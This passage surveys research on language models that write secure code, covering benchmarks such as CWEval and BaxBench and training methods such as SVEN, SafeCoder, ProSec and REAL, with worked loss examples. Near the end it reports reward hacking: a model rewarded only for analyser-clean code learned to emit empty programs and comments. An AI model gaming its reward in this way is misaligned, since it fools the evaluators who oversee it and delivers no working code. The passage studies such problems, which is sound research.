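CWEval has few tasks for each kind of mistake. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that several CWE entries depend on only one or two. The rate for a single entry may therefore reflect the details of one task. For example, Cannavale and colleagues published conditional vulnerability rates for 12 models on three entries related to memory errors (CWE-120, CWE-125 and CWE-190). Of these 36 rates, 30 were zero and the other six were 0.9 or 1. A rate of 1 for out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) may mean only that a model repeated the same mistake every time it attempted one task.

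Passing a security test shows only that the chosen attack failed. The true share of secure programs can therefore be lower than the score, but not higher unless the tests wrongly reject secure programs. Functional tests have the same limitation, so Santos de Moura and colleagues call a program that passes them "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

Some prompts also steer models towards the mistake. In one Python task, the prompt imports an unsafe loader for YAML, a format for configuration files. Most of the programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected used that loader, and all of those were insecure. About one in five called a safe alternative, and all of those passed. In a task about unpacking archives, C and C++ programs copied example code in the prompt that did not check where the files would go. Pearce and colleagues had found in 2021 that Copilot tended to match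 the code around it, and these tasks partly measure the same tendency. The tasks are not unrealistic, since real projects contain unsafe examples too, but a high failure rate on them does not mean that the model would choose the unsafe function if the prompt did not suggest it.

CWEval's original limit of 2,048 tokens per answer is too short for models that reason at length before writing code. These models may fail only because they run out of tokens. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for most models. They also warn that newer models may have seen the tasks in training, which could inflate their scores.

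Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports an average joint pass rate below 50% for six models without security advice, with ten attempts per task. The four open-weight models that Al Mamun and Uddin tested reached 64% to 76% with five attempts. The papers tested different models, which may explain much of the difference.

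### From single functions to whole programs

CWEval tests one function at a time, but real programs consist of many functions that depend on one another. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) ask models to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. They pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks, giving 392 tasks. Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them by studying solutions from people and a model. Some attacks send hostile requests to the running application. Others search its files and database for badly protected secrets, such as passwords.

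Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each of the 11 models tested. The best joint pass rate was 35%. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. A more basic limitation for buffer overflows is that none of BaxBench's six languages is C or C++.

*SECODEPLT* covers C and C++, along with Python and Java. Its C and C++ tasks start from real flaws in open-source projects, each with a known input that triggers it. The model rewrites the vulnerable function, or the vulnerable part of it, from a description and the surrounding definitions. The benchmark then puts the new code back into the project, recompiles it and runs the triggering input along with functional tests. The functional tests use inputs from fuzzing the repaired version of the project that did not crash it.

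One example comes from software that decodes raw photographs from Nikon cameras. The original function checked that an image's width and height were above zero and below an upper limit. But the code that decompresses the image also requires an even width, which the function did not check. A model can only infer this requirement from the decompression code, so the benchmark includes that code in the prompt. A test of an isolated function with a complete description would not measure whether a model can find such a rule.

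The two best models that *SECODEPLT* tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, failed the functional tests on more than half of the C and C++ tasks, so a low joint pass rate may reflect difficulty with unfamiliar code as much as a tendency to write insecure code. Those models are old, but the same problem affects any evaluation of a small model on real projects.

*SecRepoBench* (Dilgren, Chiniya and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects and found that results on self-contained programs did not carry over to these projects. A model that beats another on CWEval may therefore not write safer code inside a large C program.

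## SafeCoder and a C study: fine-tuning on repaired code

The simplest way to train a model to write secure code is to show it repaired versions of insecure programs. Two projects at ETH Zurich, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), used programmers' fixes to real software. In 2025, a group at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea instead wrote rules that repaired C programs automatically. SafeCoder has become a common baseline for newer methods, including ProSec and SecCoderX.

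### SVEN: steering a model without changing it

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a prefix, a short series of learned vectors that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. For a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, the prefix has eight positions and adds about 0.1% to the parameter count. He and Vechev trained one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, and used the vulnerable-code prefix to test how far an attacker could degrade the model. A developer who wants secure code attaches only the secure-code prefix.

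The training data consists of 803 pairs of functions, each before and after a security fix. Training makes the secure version of the changed code more likely with the secure prefix and less likely with the insecure prefix. In the unchanged code, it penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, to preserve the ability to write working programs. He and Vechev found that the model solved fewer programming problems when they gave security too much weight, and wrote less secure code when they gave preservation too much.

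With the chosen weights, the share of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's programs that CodeQL classified as secure rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. The share of *HumanEval* problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. He and Vechev call such reductions slight, but this one is about a sixth of the original score.

For one C prompt, the model had to write code that gets the value at position `i`, entered by the user, in an array of three numbers. The original model often checked only that `i < 3`, so a negative number could make the program read memory before the array. With the secure prefix, the model almost always wrote `i < 3 && i >= 0`.

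A second C example is less convincing. It adapts the Copilot scenario in which CodeQL reported an overflow that could not happen. He and Vechev describe an answer as unsafe because it prints a random number between 0 and 1 into a ten-byte buffer. But with six decimals, the number takes eight characters (e.g. `0.840188`) plus the terminator, so it fits. SVEN raised the share of secure answers in this scenario from 34% to 79%, and some of that gain may come from avoiding CodeQL's warning without removing a real overflow.

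### SafeCoder's loss

SafeCoder, described by He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, moves security training into instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Each security example contains a request, a secure program and a vulnerable version of the same program. A comparison of the two programs marks the tokens that differ, which make up about 9% of the code. Training then tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

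security loss = −Σ log P(secure token) − Σ log(1 − P(vulnerable token))

P is the probability the model assigns to a token given the request and the preceding code. The first sum is the ordinary next-token loss, limited to the marked tokens of the secure program. The second sum, the unlikelihood loss, covers the marked tokens of the vulnerable program and grows as the model assigns them higher probability.

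Suppose the model is writing the greeting program and has reached the name of the input function. Each name is one token, and the model gives `fgets` a probability of 0.2 and `gets` 0.7. With natural logarithms, these tokens contribute 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81 to the loss. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, their contribution falls to 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62. The lines that remove the newline also differ between the two programs, so the model would learn them along with `fgets`.

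The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of `gets` directly, which plain supervised fine-tuning does not do. The first part of SafeCoder's loss also penalises any fall in the probability of the secure token, a penalty that DPO lacks.

To keep the model useful, He and colleagues mixed the security examples with ordinary requests and answers, such as 33,000 coding examples for the code models. They applied the usual loss to every token of the ordinary examples. When they trained SVEN and SafeCoder on the same data, SVEN produced more secure code that worked less often, while SafeCoder did well on both security and working code.

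With the full SafeCoder method, StarCoder-1B produced secure code 92.1% of the time. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered the rate to 87.0%, and training on every token instead of only the marked ones lowered it to 79.9%. For Phi-2, either change lowered the rate by 11 to 12 percentage points.

### 465 examples from 145 million commits

Good training pairs are scarce. A commit (a saved change to a project's code) may fix a flaw but also rename variables or add a feature, so He and Vechev had read candidate fixes by hand for SVEN. When they trained on about 19 times as many pairs without this inspection, the model did worse on both security and function.

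SafeCoder automates the selection:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Commits in public GitHub projects | 145 million |
| Small changes whose description contains relevant keywords | 150,000 |
| Changes in projects that CodeQL could analyse | 25,000 |
| Changes after which CodeQL no longer reported the flaw | 1,211 |
| Examples kept after cleaning and rebalancing | 465 |

Most of the 150,000 candidates were dropped because CodeQL could not analyse the project, usually due to a missing library. For each remaining example, GPT-4 wrote a request that fitted both versions of the code without mentioning security.

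Only 53 of the 465 examples are in C or C++, and 26 of those concern CWE-119 or CWE-787. He et al. supplied the ten null-pointer examples separately because those from GitHub were too similar. They then added SVEN's existing 803 hand-checked pairs, of which about 423 are in C or C++. Nearly nine in ten of SafeCoder's C and C++ examples therefore came from SVEN.

Six models produced secure code 59% to 70% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning, and 89% to 93% of the time with SafeCoder. First-attempt scores on *HumanEval* fell for all six, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The table shows the percentage of StarCoder-1B's programs that were secure in some of the C scenarios.

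| Task | Ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Read typed input (CWE-676, dangerous functions) | 100 | 100 |
| Index a fixed array (CWE-119) | 57 | 94 |
| Check an array index, first version (CWE-125) | 48 | 91 |
| Check an array index, second version (CWE-125) | 91 | 85 |
| Add a large number to an integer (CWE-190) | 14 | 76 |
| Allocate a record and set its value (CWE-476) | 26 | 99 |
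| Convert numbers to text (CWE-787) | 0 | 100 |

The task closest to the greeting program left no room for improvement. The largest gain came from the number-conversion task, where CodeQL's result is doubtful. But the gains in array indexing and null-pointer checks suggest that the model also learned useful patterns.

Fine-tuning did not reliably improve security on weaknesses absent from the training data. On Python tasks for those CWE entries, the share of StarCoder-1B's code that was secure fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 57.7% to 67.4%.

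CodeQL both selected SafeCoder's new training pairs and graded the results, so the improvement may be overstated for the same reason as with CyberSecEval's detector. SafeCoder's functional tests used separate sets of small Python problems, so they don't show whether the secure C programs worked. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, later re-tested SVEN and SafeCoder on Python tasks, checking security and function on the same programs.

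### Repairing C programs by rule

The Sungkyunkwan group made its own fixes to make up for the shortage. In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) started from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. They selected C programs that call functions such as `malloc`, which reserves memory, and scanned them with CodeQL. The tool reported 129,441 flaws in 37,540 files.

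The researchers then wrote rules that match patterns in a program's text and rewrite it. The rules add bounds checks to array accesses and null-pointer checks after `malloc`, replace `strcpy` with `snprintf`, and insert code to release memory and close files. A second scan found 6,122 remaining flaws. The researchers discarded the files that contained them, which left 33,975 programs, more than 70 times as many examples as SafeCoder collected. They paired each program with its contest problem.

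A rule can remove an overflow and still break a program. Suppose a rule changes `strcpy(dest, src)` to `snprintf(dest, sizeof(dest), "%s", src)`. If `dest` is a 16-byte array, the limit is 16 bytes, as intended. But if `dest` is a pointer passed to the function, `sizeof(dest)` gives the size of the pointer, which is eight bytes on most current computers. The program would then cut any longer string to seven characters. Chae and colleagues checked the syntax of the repaired code and scanned it again, but they report no tests of whether it still worked.

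They used the programs to train four models in two ways, both of which leave the original weights unchanged. Prefix tuning, the technique behind SVEN, adds learned vectors at every layer of the model, while prompt tuning adds them only at the input. They trained only on the repaired programs, whereas SVEN also uses the vulnerable versions as negative examples.

Each model answered 68 prompts from the *LLMSecEval* dataset (Tony, Mutas and colleagues, 2023). A Codex model wrote the dataset's prompts by describing programs that Copilot had produced in the 2021 study. The dataset has no functional tests, and its secure reference solutions are only in Python, so Chae and colleagues could not readily check whether the C answers worked. They checked whether each answer compiled and scanned those that did with CodeQL. They counted a file as "secure" if it compiled and CodeQL reported no findings.

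StarCoder2-7B with prefix tuning had the best overall results. The table compares prefix tuning with prompt tuning on the same model, using file counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Before training | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 33 | 38 | 14 |
| Compiled, with findings | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| Compiled, no findings ("secure") | 19 | 26 | 43 |
| Compilation rate | 51% | 44% | 79% |
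| Total CodeQL findings | 44 | 8 | 27 |

With prefix tuning, findings for the buffer-overflow entries CWE-119, CWE-120 and CWE-121 fell from 17 to 1, and memory leaks fell from 8 to 5. Unchecked return values rose from 5 to 6, even though they accounted for more than half of the flaws in the original training programs. Many repaired examples of a mistake were evidently not enough to teach the model to avoid it.

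The number of remaining findings rose from 14 to 15, but Chae and colleagues do not list their types. If these findings include out-of-bounds writes filed under CWE-787, the fall from 17 to 1 overstates the improvement in memory safety, because the two groups of entries overlap.

### How compilation distorts the results

Prompt tuning reduced findings the most, from 44 to 8. It also reduced the number of programs that compiled from 35 to 30, and a program that does not compile cannot add findings. Prefix tuning left more than three times as many findings as prompt tuning but produced 17 more secure files.

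Counting secure files creates the opposite problem, because code that fails to compile then looks vulnerable. Chae and colleagues write that their best model still generates vulnerable code in 25 of 68 cases, but 14 of those files did not compile, and CodeQL found flaws in only the other 11.

Better compilation also explains much of the rise from 19 to 43 secure files. Before training, 35 programs compiled, and 54% of them were free of findings. At that rate, the 54 programs that compiled after training would have included about 29 secure files, so by this estimate 10 of the 24 additional files come from better compilation. The estimate rises to 15 if the calculation is done in the other order, because applying the improved rate to the original 35 programs gives only about 28 secure files.

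The researchers suggest that compilation improved because the repaired code was better structured. Any set of complete contest programs might also have taught the models to write C that compiles. The study did not include a model trained on the unrepaired versions, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

CodeGen-16B provides a cleaner test of security because 39 of its programs compiled both before and after prompt tuning. Total findings fell from 72 to 24, but the number of secure files rose only from 22 to 25. Most of the improvement came from fewer flaws per insecure program. With StarCoder2-3B, 20 more programs compiled after prompt tuning, so total findings rose from 34 to 38 and secure files rose from 20 to 36.

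Measuring security as a share of compiled programs can also mislead, because the share can rise while the number of secure programs falls. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) trained two models on code from 4,900 real vulnerability fixes in C and C++. In one C++ test, the share of CodeLlama-7B's compiled programs that CodeQL judged secure rose from 59.7% to 65.1%. But the number that compiled fell from 643 to 527 out of 780, and the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343. In C, the best version of the training data raised CodeGen2-7B's number of secure programs from 403 to 444.

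Most of the compilation failures that Li and colleagues inspected came from mistakes such as using undeclared names. Fixes from real projects often call functions that exist only in those projects, which may have taught the models to do the same. He and Vechev excluded such fixes from SVEN's data. In its ten C test scenarios, the average number of programs that failed to compile rose only from about 5 to 7 out of 250, so compilation failures explain little of SVEN's improvement there.

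*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) reports compilation failures separately, counting them as neither secure nor vulnerable. Before repair, Qwen2.5's code failed to compile on 27% of the tasks, DeepSeek Coder's on 42% and CodeLlama's on 46%. With failure rates that high, a change in how often code compiles can easily outweigh a change in how often it is secure.

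## ProSec: preference pairs made from the model's own mistakes

SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits produced only 465 examples. According to *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), one reason for the shortage is that programmers discard most insecure code before they commit anything, so it never reaches public repositories. ProSec instead collects mistakes from the model it will train.

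ProSec also comes later in training than SafeCoder. SafeCoder mixes security examples into instruction tuning, and many code models go through further rounds of training after that. To add SafeCoder to a finished model, a developer would have to redo instruction tuning and everything that followed. ProSec adds one round of preference optimisation to the finished model.

### From a CWE entry to a preference pair

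The procedure needs a general-purpose language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), a static analyser and the target model, which is the code model to be trained.

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations in which a given CWE entry tends to arise in a given programming language. It then rewrites ordinary coding requests so that each involves one of these situations.
2. The target model answers each rewritten request several times.
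3. The analyser scans the answers and picks out the insecure ones.
4. The target model receives each insecure answer, together with the CWE entry and the analyser's finding, and tries several times to repair it.
5. The analyser scans the repairs. A repair with no findings becomes the better answer in a preference pair, and the original insecure answer becomes the worse one.

Suppose an ordinary request is for a C program that sorts a fixed list of names. The rewritten request for CWE-120 (copying without checking the size) might be for a program that reads names from the user into fixed-length records and then sorts them. The target model uses `strcpy`, the analyser flags it, and the model's repair uses `snprintf` with the size of the record. The model then trains on the rewritten request and both programs.

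The rewriting matters because ordinary requests seldom lead a model to make these mistakes. Only about 0.7% of the requests in a standard training collection led to code that the analyser flagged, and the rewritten requests produced 25 times as much vulnerable code. Claude wrote 10,000 requests for each CWE entry. Many were alike, so Xu and colleagues grouped them by similarity and kept one from each of 2,000 groups. The requests for one entry cost about $5.

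Extensively trained models often write insecure code when given only the request, but they can fix it once someone points out the flaw. The repair step relies on this ability, so both programs in a pair come from the target model. This keeps the training close to code the model already writes, which should help avoid the compilation failures that Li and colleagues saw after training on fixes from real projects.

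Xu and colleagues discard repairs with syntax errors, very short repairs, near-duplicates, and repairs in which the model skipped part of the program with a remark such as "remain unchanged". None of these filters tests whether the repaired program still works. If the target model removes the vulnerability from the name-sorting program by deleting the code that reads the names, the result can still become the better answer in a preference pair if it parses and is long enough.

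### Keeping security fixes out of ordinary tasks

A model trained only on security pairs can learn to apply fixes where they don't belong. Suppose the repaired web programs all call a function that cleans up text before displaying it, and none of the insecure programs do. The model may learn to call this function everywhere, including in a program that only prints text to a terminal, where cleaning the text would change the output.

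ProSec therefore adds ordinary-task pairs. Each pair uses the original request, from before Claude rewrote it. The better answer is the target model's normal answer, and the worse answer is the repaired program from the corresponding security pair. In the example, the original request is to sort a fixed list of names, so a program that just sorts the list is the better answer, and the repaired program, which reads names into records, is the worse one. Because the repaired program is the better answer in the security pair but the worse answer here, the model has to learn when the fix belongs.

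Some of the many candidates for these pairs protect the model's ordinary skills better than others. To find them, Xu and colleagues do a trial run, training the target model on security pairs alone for 1,000 steps and saving a copy every 100 steps. For each copy, they measure the average log-probability per token of the repaired program given the security request, and of the normal answer given the ordinary request. If the normal answer becomes less likely as the repaired program becomes more likely, security training is displacing that answer, and the pair is worth including.

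The score is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It compares every two saved copies and checks whether the two log-probabilities moved in opposite directions or in the same direction:

score = (opposite movements − same movements) ÷ number of comparisons

Here is a small example with four saved copies:

| Saved copy | Repaired program | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.55 |
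| 3 | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Four copies give six comparisons. The log-probabilities move in opposite directions in five of them and rise together only between copies 3 and 4, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. For each security pair, Xu and colleagues keep the two ordinary-task pairs with the highest scores, then drop the lowest-scoring 20% of all the remaining pairs.

### The SimPO loss on one pair

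The target model trains on a shuffled mixture of both kinds of pair. The training method is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, developed for general chat models. For one pair with a better answer *w* and a worse answer *l*, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β × log P(w) ÷ |w| − β × log P(l) ÷ |l| − γ )

P is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer given the request, and |w| and |l| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. DPO also uses the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The constant β scales the scores, and γ is the margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the other's. The example below sets β to 1.5 and γ to 0.5.

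Before training, the `fgets` version of the greeting program might have 60 tokens and a total log-probability of −36, or −0.6 per token. The `gets` version might have 20 tokens and a total of −8, or −0.4 per token. The number inside σ is then 1.5 × (−0.6) − 1.5 × (−0.4) − 0.5 = −0.8, and the loss is 1.17. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training.

| | `fgets`, per token | `gets`, per token | Number inside σ | Loss |
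|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 1.17 |
| `fgets` more likely, `gets` less likely | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| Both less likely | −0.8 | −2.0 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

Dividing by length matters for security pairs because repairs often add lines. Without it, the `fgets` program would start 28 points behind, largely because it is longer. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, their models produced long, repetitive text.

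As the last row of the table shows, SimPO's loss can fall even when the secure program becomes less likely, a weakness it shares with DPO. SimPO also has no frozen copy of the original model to keep the new one close to it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. They did not see this happen with careful tuning, which they credit to a small learning rate and training data that covers many kinds of task. In ProSec, the ordinary-task pairs supply much of that variety.

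### Results in C and on general coding

Xu and colleagues used ProSec to train Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the instruction-tuned version of Meta's CodeLlama-7B, then tested them on 694 CyberSecEval prompts in five languages. In C, the share of code that the analyser flagged as vulnerable fell from 72.17% to 44.27% for Phi-3-mini and from 67.21% to 32.50% for CodeLlama-7B.

For comparison, ProSec also ran the preference stage on SafeCoder's data, pairing its secure programs with its vulnerable ones. The last two columns of the table give first-attempt scores on multilingual versions of *HumanEval* and of MBPP, another set of small programming problems. All figures are percentages.

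| Model and training data | Vulnerable, C | Vulnerable, C++ | Vulnerable, all languages | *HumanEval* | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, before | 72.17 | 30.26 | 50.57 | 32.39 | 40.53 |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder data | 66.46 | 22.95 | 44.72 | 28.93 | 41.79 |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec | 44.27 | 20.74 | 33.47 | 34.15 | 44.03 |
| CodeLlama-7B, before | 67.21 | 43.57 | 52.04 | 24.88 | 34.52 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder data | 56.92 | 28.98 | 40.33 | 27.76 | 35.33 |
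| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 32.50 | 16.67 | 26.04 | 29.02 | 39.89 |

ProSec's main claim is that its models are 25.2% to 35.4% "more secure" than those trained on SafeCoder's data. These are relative reductions in vulnerable code, equal to 11 and 14 percentage points. The advantage is much larger in C, at 22 and 24 points. There is almost no advantage in Python, where CodeLlama-7B's rate of vulnerable code was 20.00% with ProSec and 19.73% with SafeCoder's data. SafeCoder's own collection had few C examples, which may explain some of this pattern.

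General coding scores rose slightly for both models, including on the C and C++ versions of the problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the security requests were harder than typical training requests and so gave the models useful practice. But these scores come from short, general problems, so they don't show whether the programs that passed the security scan did what their prompts asked. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) later found that ProSec's models lost much of their ability to write working code on security prompts.

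### The same kind of analyser in training and testing

Xu and colleagues assume that the analyser's verdicts are correct. They took the analyser from earlier work that includes CyberSecEval, which also supplied the test prompts. A repair therefore qualifies for training if no rule matches it, which is much the same criterion an answer must meet to pass the test.

Any mistake in the rules then affects both training and the test. An unsafe copying loop that no rule matches can become the preferred answer in a pair and later pass the test. False alarms also keep safe repairs that still call `strcpy` out of the pairs. The model would learn to avoid certain function names, which is often good practice in C, without necessarily learning to check that the data fits in the buffer.

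The comparison with SafeCoder is also uneven, because SafeCoder's new examples were selected with CodeQL and the results were graded with a different analyser. Some of ProSec's lead may come from training on the grader's rules. Much of the improvement in C is probably real, since the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule against `strcpy` is to use a function that takes a size limit. But the drop from 67.21% to 32.50% is in flagged code, so it is a poor estimate of how many overflows the training removed.

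### What happens with few ordinary-task pairs

Xu and colleagues varied what share of the candidate ordinary-task pairs they included in the training data, while leaving the security pairs unchanged. They also compared their selection method with random selection. To save computing time, they measured vulnerable code on a sample of the test prompts. "Utility" is the pass rate on general programming problems.

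| Share of ordinary-task pairs used | Vulnerable, selected | Utility, selected | Vulnerable, random | Utility, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.92% | 15.28% | 6.02% | 12.30% |
| 0.3 | 27.54% | 42.13% | 32.78% | 41.84% |
| 0.7 | 25.58% | 45.12% | 30.92% | 47.26% |

With a share of 0.1, 5.92% of the model's code was vulnerable, by far the lowest rate in the paper apart from a similar result in the random group. But the model solved only 15.28% of the general problems. If it did no better on the security prompts, at most about 15% of its answers there could both work and be secure. With a share of 0.7, 25.58% of the code was vulnerable, but the model solved 45.12% of the general problems. A benchmark that measures only vulnerable code would rank the 0.1 model above the 0.7 model, even though it solved far fewer problems.

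The experiment also compared the selected pairs with random ones. At shares of 0.3 and 0.7, models trained on the selected pairs produced vulnerable code about five points less often. Selection had a small, inconsistent effect on utility, and at 0.7 the random pairs did two points better.

Ordinary-task pairs appear to make a model's code only slightly less secure, even though they could teach it to leave out bounds checks whenever a request does not sound dangerous. When Xu and colleagues added such pairs to SafeCoder's data, vulnerable code rose from 33.1% to 34.4%, while utility rose from 43.4% to 46.1%.

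ProSec's dataset is about seven times as large as SafeCoder's, so size could also explain its results. In the same set of tests, training on the full ProSec dataset left 25.0% of the code vulnerable, and training on a random subset the size of SafeCoder's dataset left 28.9%. The subset's result is still 4.2 points better than SafeCoder's, so roughly half of ProSec's 8.1-point advantage remains when the datasets are equally large.

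A developer can also skip the training and run the analyser each time the model writes code. Xu and colleagues had Phi-3-mini, without ProSec training, revise its own code whenever the analyser flagged it. Up to five revisions left 26.3% of the code vulnerable, about the same as ProSec's 25.0%, and up to ten left 19.4%. The revisions make every answer slower, which matters more in an autocomplete tool than when a programmer is willing to wait.

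### Fine-tuning or preference training

Xu and colleagues conclude that security training works better as a preference stage on a finished model than as part of instruction tuning. With ProSec, 26.04% of CodeLlama-7B's code was vulnerable, compared with 42.88% when SafeCoder's data was used during instruction tuning. But these two models differ in both their training data and the stage at which it was used. A third model, trained on SafeCoder's data in a preference stage, helps separate the two effects.

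| Data | Stage | Vulnerable, C | Vulnerable, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | Instruction tuning | 63.96% | 42.88% |
| SafeCoder | Preference stage | 56.92% | 40.33% |
| ProSec | Preference stage | 32.50% | 26.04% |

Using SafeCoder's data for preference training instead of instruction tuning reduced vulnerable code by less than 3 points overall and by 7 points in C. Switching to ProSec's data reduced it by another 14 points overall and 24 in C, so most of the improvement came from the data. The small effect of changing the stage is uncertain, because the instruction-tuned SafeCoder model started from the base CodeLlama-7B, while the other two models started from a version that Meta had already instruction-tuned.

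Yin, Ni and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (July 2025). They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 3,145 pairs, using supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs, DPO on the pairs, or fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows the share of each model's code that passed CyberSecEval's security test before training, and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

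| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning alone | DPO alone | Further change from DPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | +12.9 | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% | +14.0 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 75.3% | +13.6 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | +13.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.1% | +12.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.2% | +16.6 | +1.7 | −0.4 |

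Fine-tuning raised the security rate from 70–77% to 84–90%. DPO alone raised it by less than 4 points, and DPO after fine-tuning changed it by less than 1 point in either direction.

Yin and colleagues had expected this result from the mathematics of DPO. In their example, a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. Changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero but makes the first answer less likely. Fine-tuning would push the first answer's probability towards 1. They argue that fine-tuning is enough when a training answer can be verified as optimal, and they include security among these cases. DPO should help more with qualities such as speed, where a better program than the training example may exist.

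Security may not belong in that group. Many programs can fill a buffer safely, so the third answer in the example could be just as secure as the first. The argument shows that DPO may fail to teach a particular secure program, but not that it fails to teach security.

The two studies differ most in where their pairs came from. In ProSec, the target model wrote the insecure programs itself. Yin and colleagues started with solutions to programming-contest problems, written by people and by models with around 33 billion parameters. They kept the solutions that passed every test, then used ProSec's methods to insert flaws. A small model might rarely write those flawed programs anyway, so making them less likely might change little. But fine-tuning on tested solutions from much larger models could teach a small model a good deal about more than security.

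ProSec's main results also come from a different preference method, SimPO, while Yin and colleagues used DPO. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods and found that SimPO did better on chat benchmarks. One likely reason is that DPO rewards change relative to the original model. Suppose a model is ten times as likely to write the `gets` program as the `fgets` program. If training halves the probability of the first and doubles that of the second, the DPO loss falls considerably, but the model is still 2.5 times as likely to use `gets`. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training on chat data, the better answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. They also stress that both methods need careful tuning, so a weak result for DPO may partly reflect its settings.

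The study by Yin and colleagues offers little direct evidence about memory safety in C. The five most common weaknesses in its tests include command injection and hard-coded passwords, but no memory errors. The security test did not check whether programs worked, so the fine-tuned models' gains are doubtful for the same reason as ProSec's. Models fine-tuned on contest solutions may also write simpler programs, which give the detector less to find.

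Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, make a comparison that does check whether the code works. They used SVEN's 803 pairs to train one copy of a model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code, then recorded how each copy's weights had changed from the original. With supervised fine-tuning, at least 85% of the weights that changed moved in the same direction in both copies, in all six models tested. This suggests that much of what the models learned was how to write code like the dataset's, whether secure or not. With a form of preference training that concentrates on the tokens where the two programs differ, that share fell to between 13% and 21% in four of the models and to about half in the other two.

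Wang and colleagues then built models by adding the secure changes to the original weights, subtracting the vulnerable ones, or doing both. They measured the joint pass rate on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, nine of them C tasks that involve memory errors or integer overflow. On average, changes from preference training raised the joint pass rate by 36.1% relative to the original model, compared with 10.3% for changes from fine-tuning. These averages are optimistic because they use whichever combination did best for each model on the test tasks. With the same combination for all six models, changes from preference training still raised the rate by an average of 28.3%.

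That result favours preference training but doesn't show that it can replace fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues started preference training from the fine-tuned copies. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), which introduced the token-focused method, also fine-tunes a model on secure code before training it on pairs. The best order may also depend on the model. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) compared preference training on base and instruction-tuned versions of five code models. The results varied by model family, but the comparison measured qualities such as readability, not security.

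## PurpCode and REAL: rewards from program analysers

ProSec collects a model's mistakes once, before training begins, whereas reinforcement learning scores new programs throughout training. REAL (May 2025) and PurpCode (July 2025) get most of these scores from static analysers and tests, while Wu and colleagues score vulnerabilities with a trained model. REAL and PurpCode train models to write Python, so neither rewards a model for avoiding buffer overflows.

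### REAL's combined reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced REAL. In early experiments on CyberSecEval's data, they rewarded a model only for code in which an analyser found no flaws. The model learned to write empty programs and comments. REAL therefore combines two scores:

reward = α × security + (1 − α) × function

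The security score is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The function score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. REAL weights the two scores equally (α = 0.5). A program that does not run gets −1.

REAL's detector does not cover C, but the greeting program can illustrate the formula. Suppose a detector reports every call to `gets`, and four tests compare the program's output with the expected greeting.

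| Program | Detector | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses `fgets` and removes the newline | No finding | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Uses `gets` | Finding | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Reads nothing and prints nothing | No finding | 0 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Copies the name in a loop with no limit | No finding | 4 of 4 | 1 |
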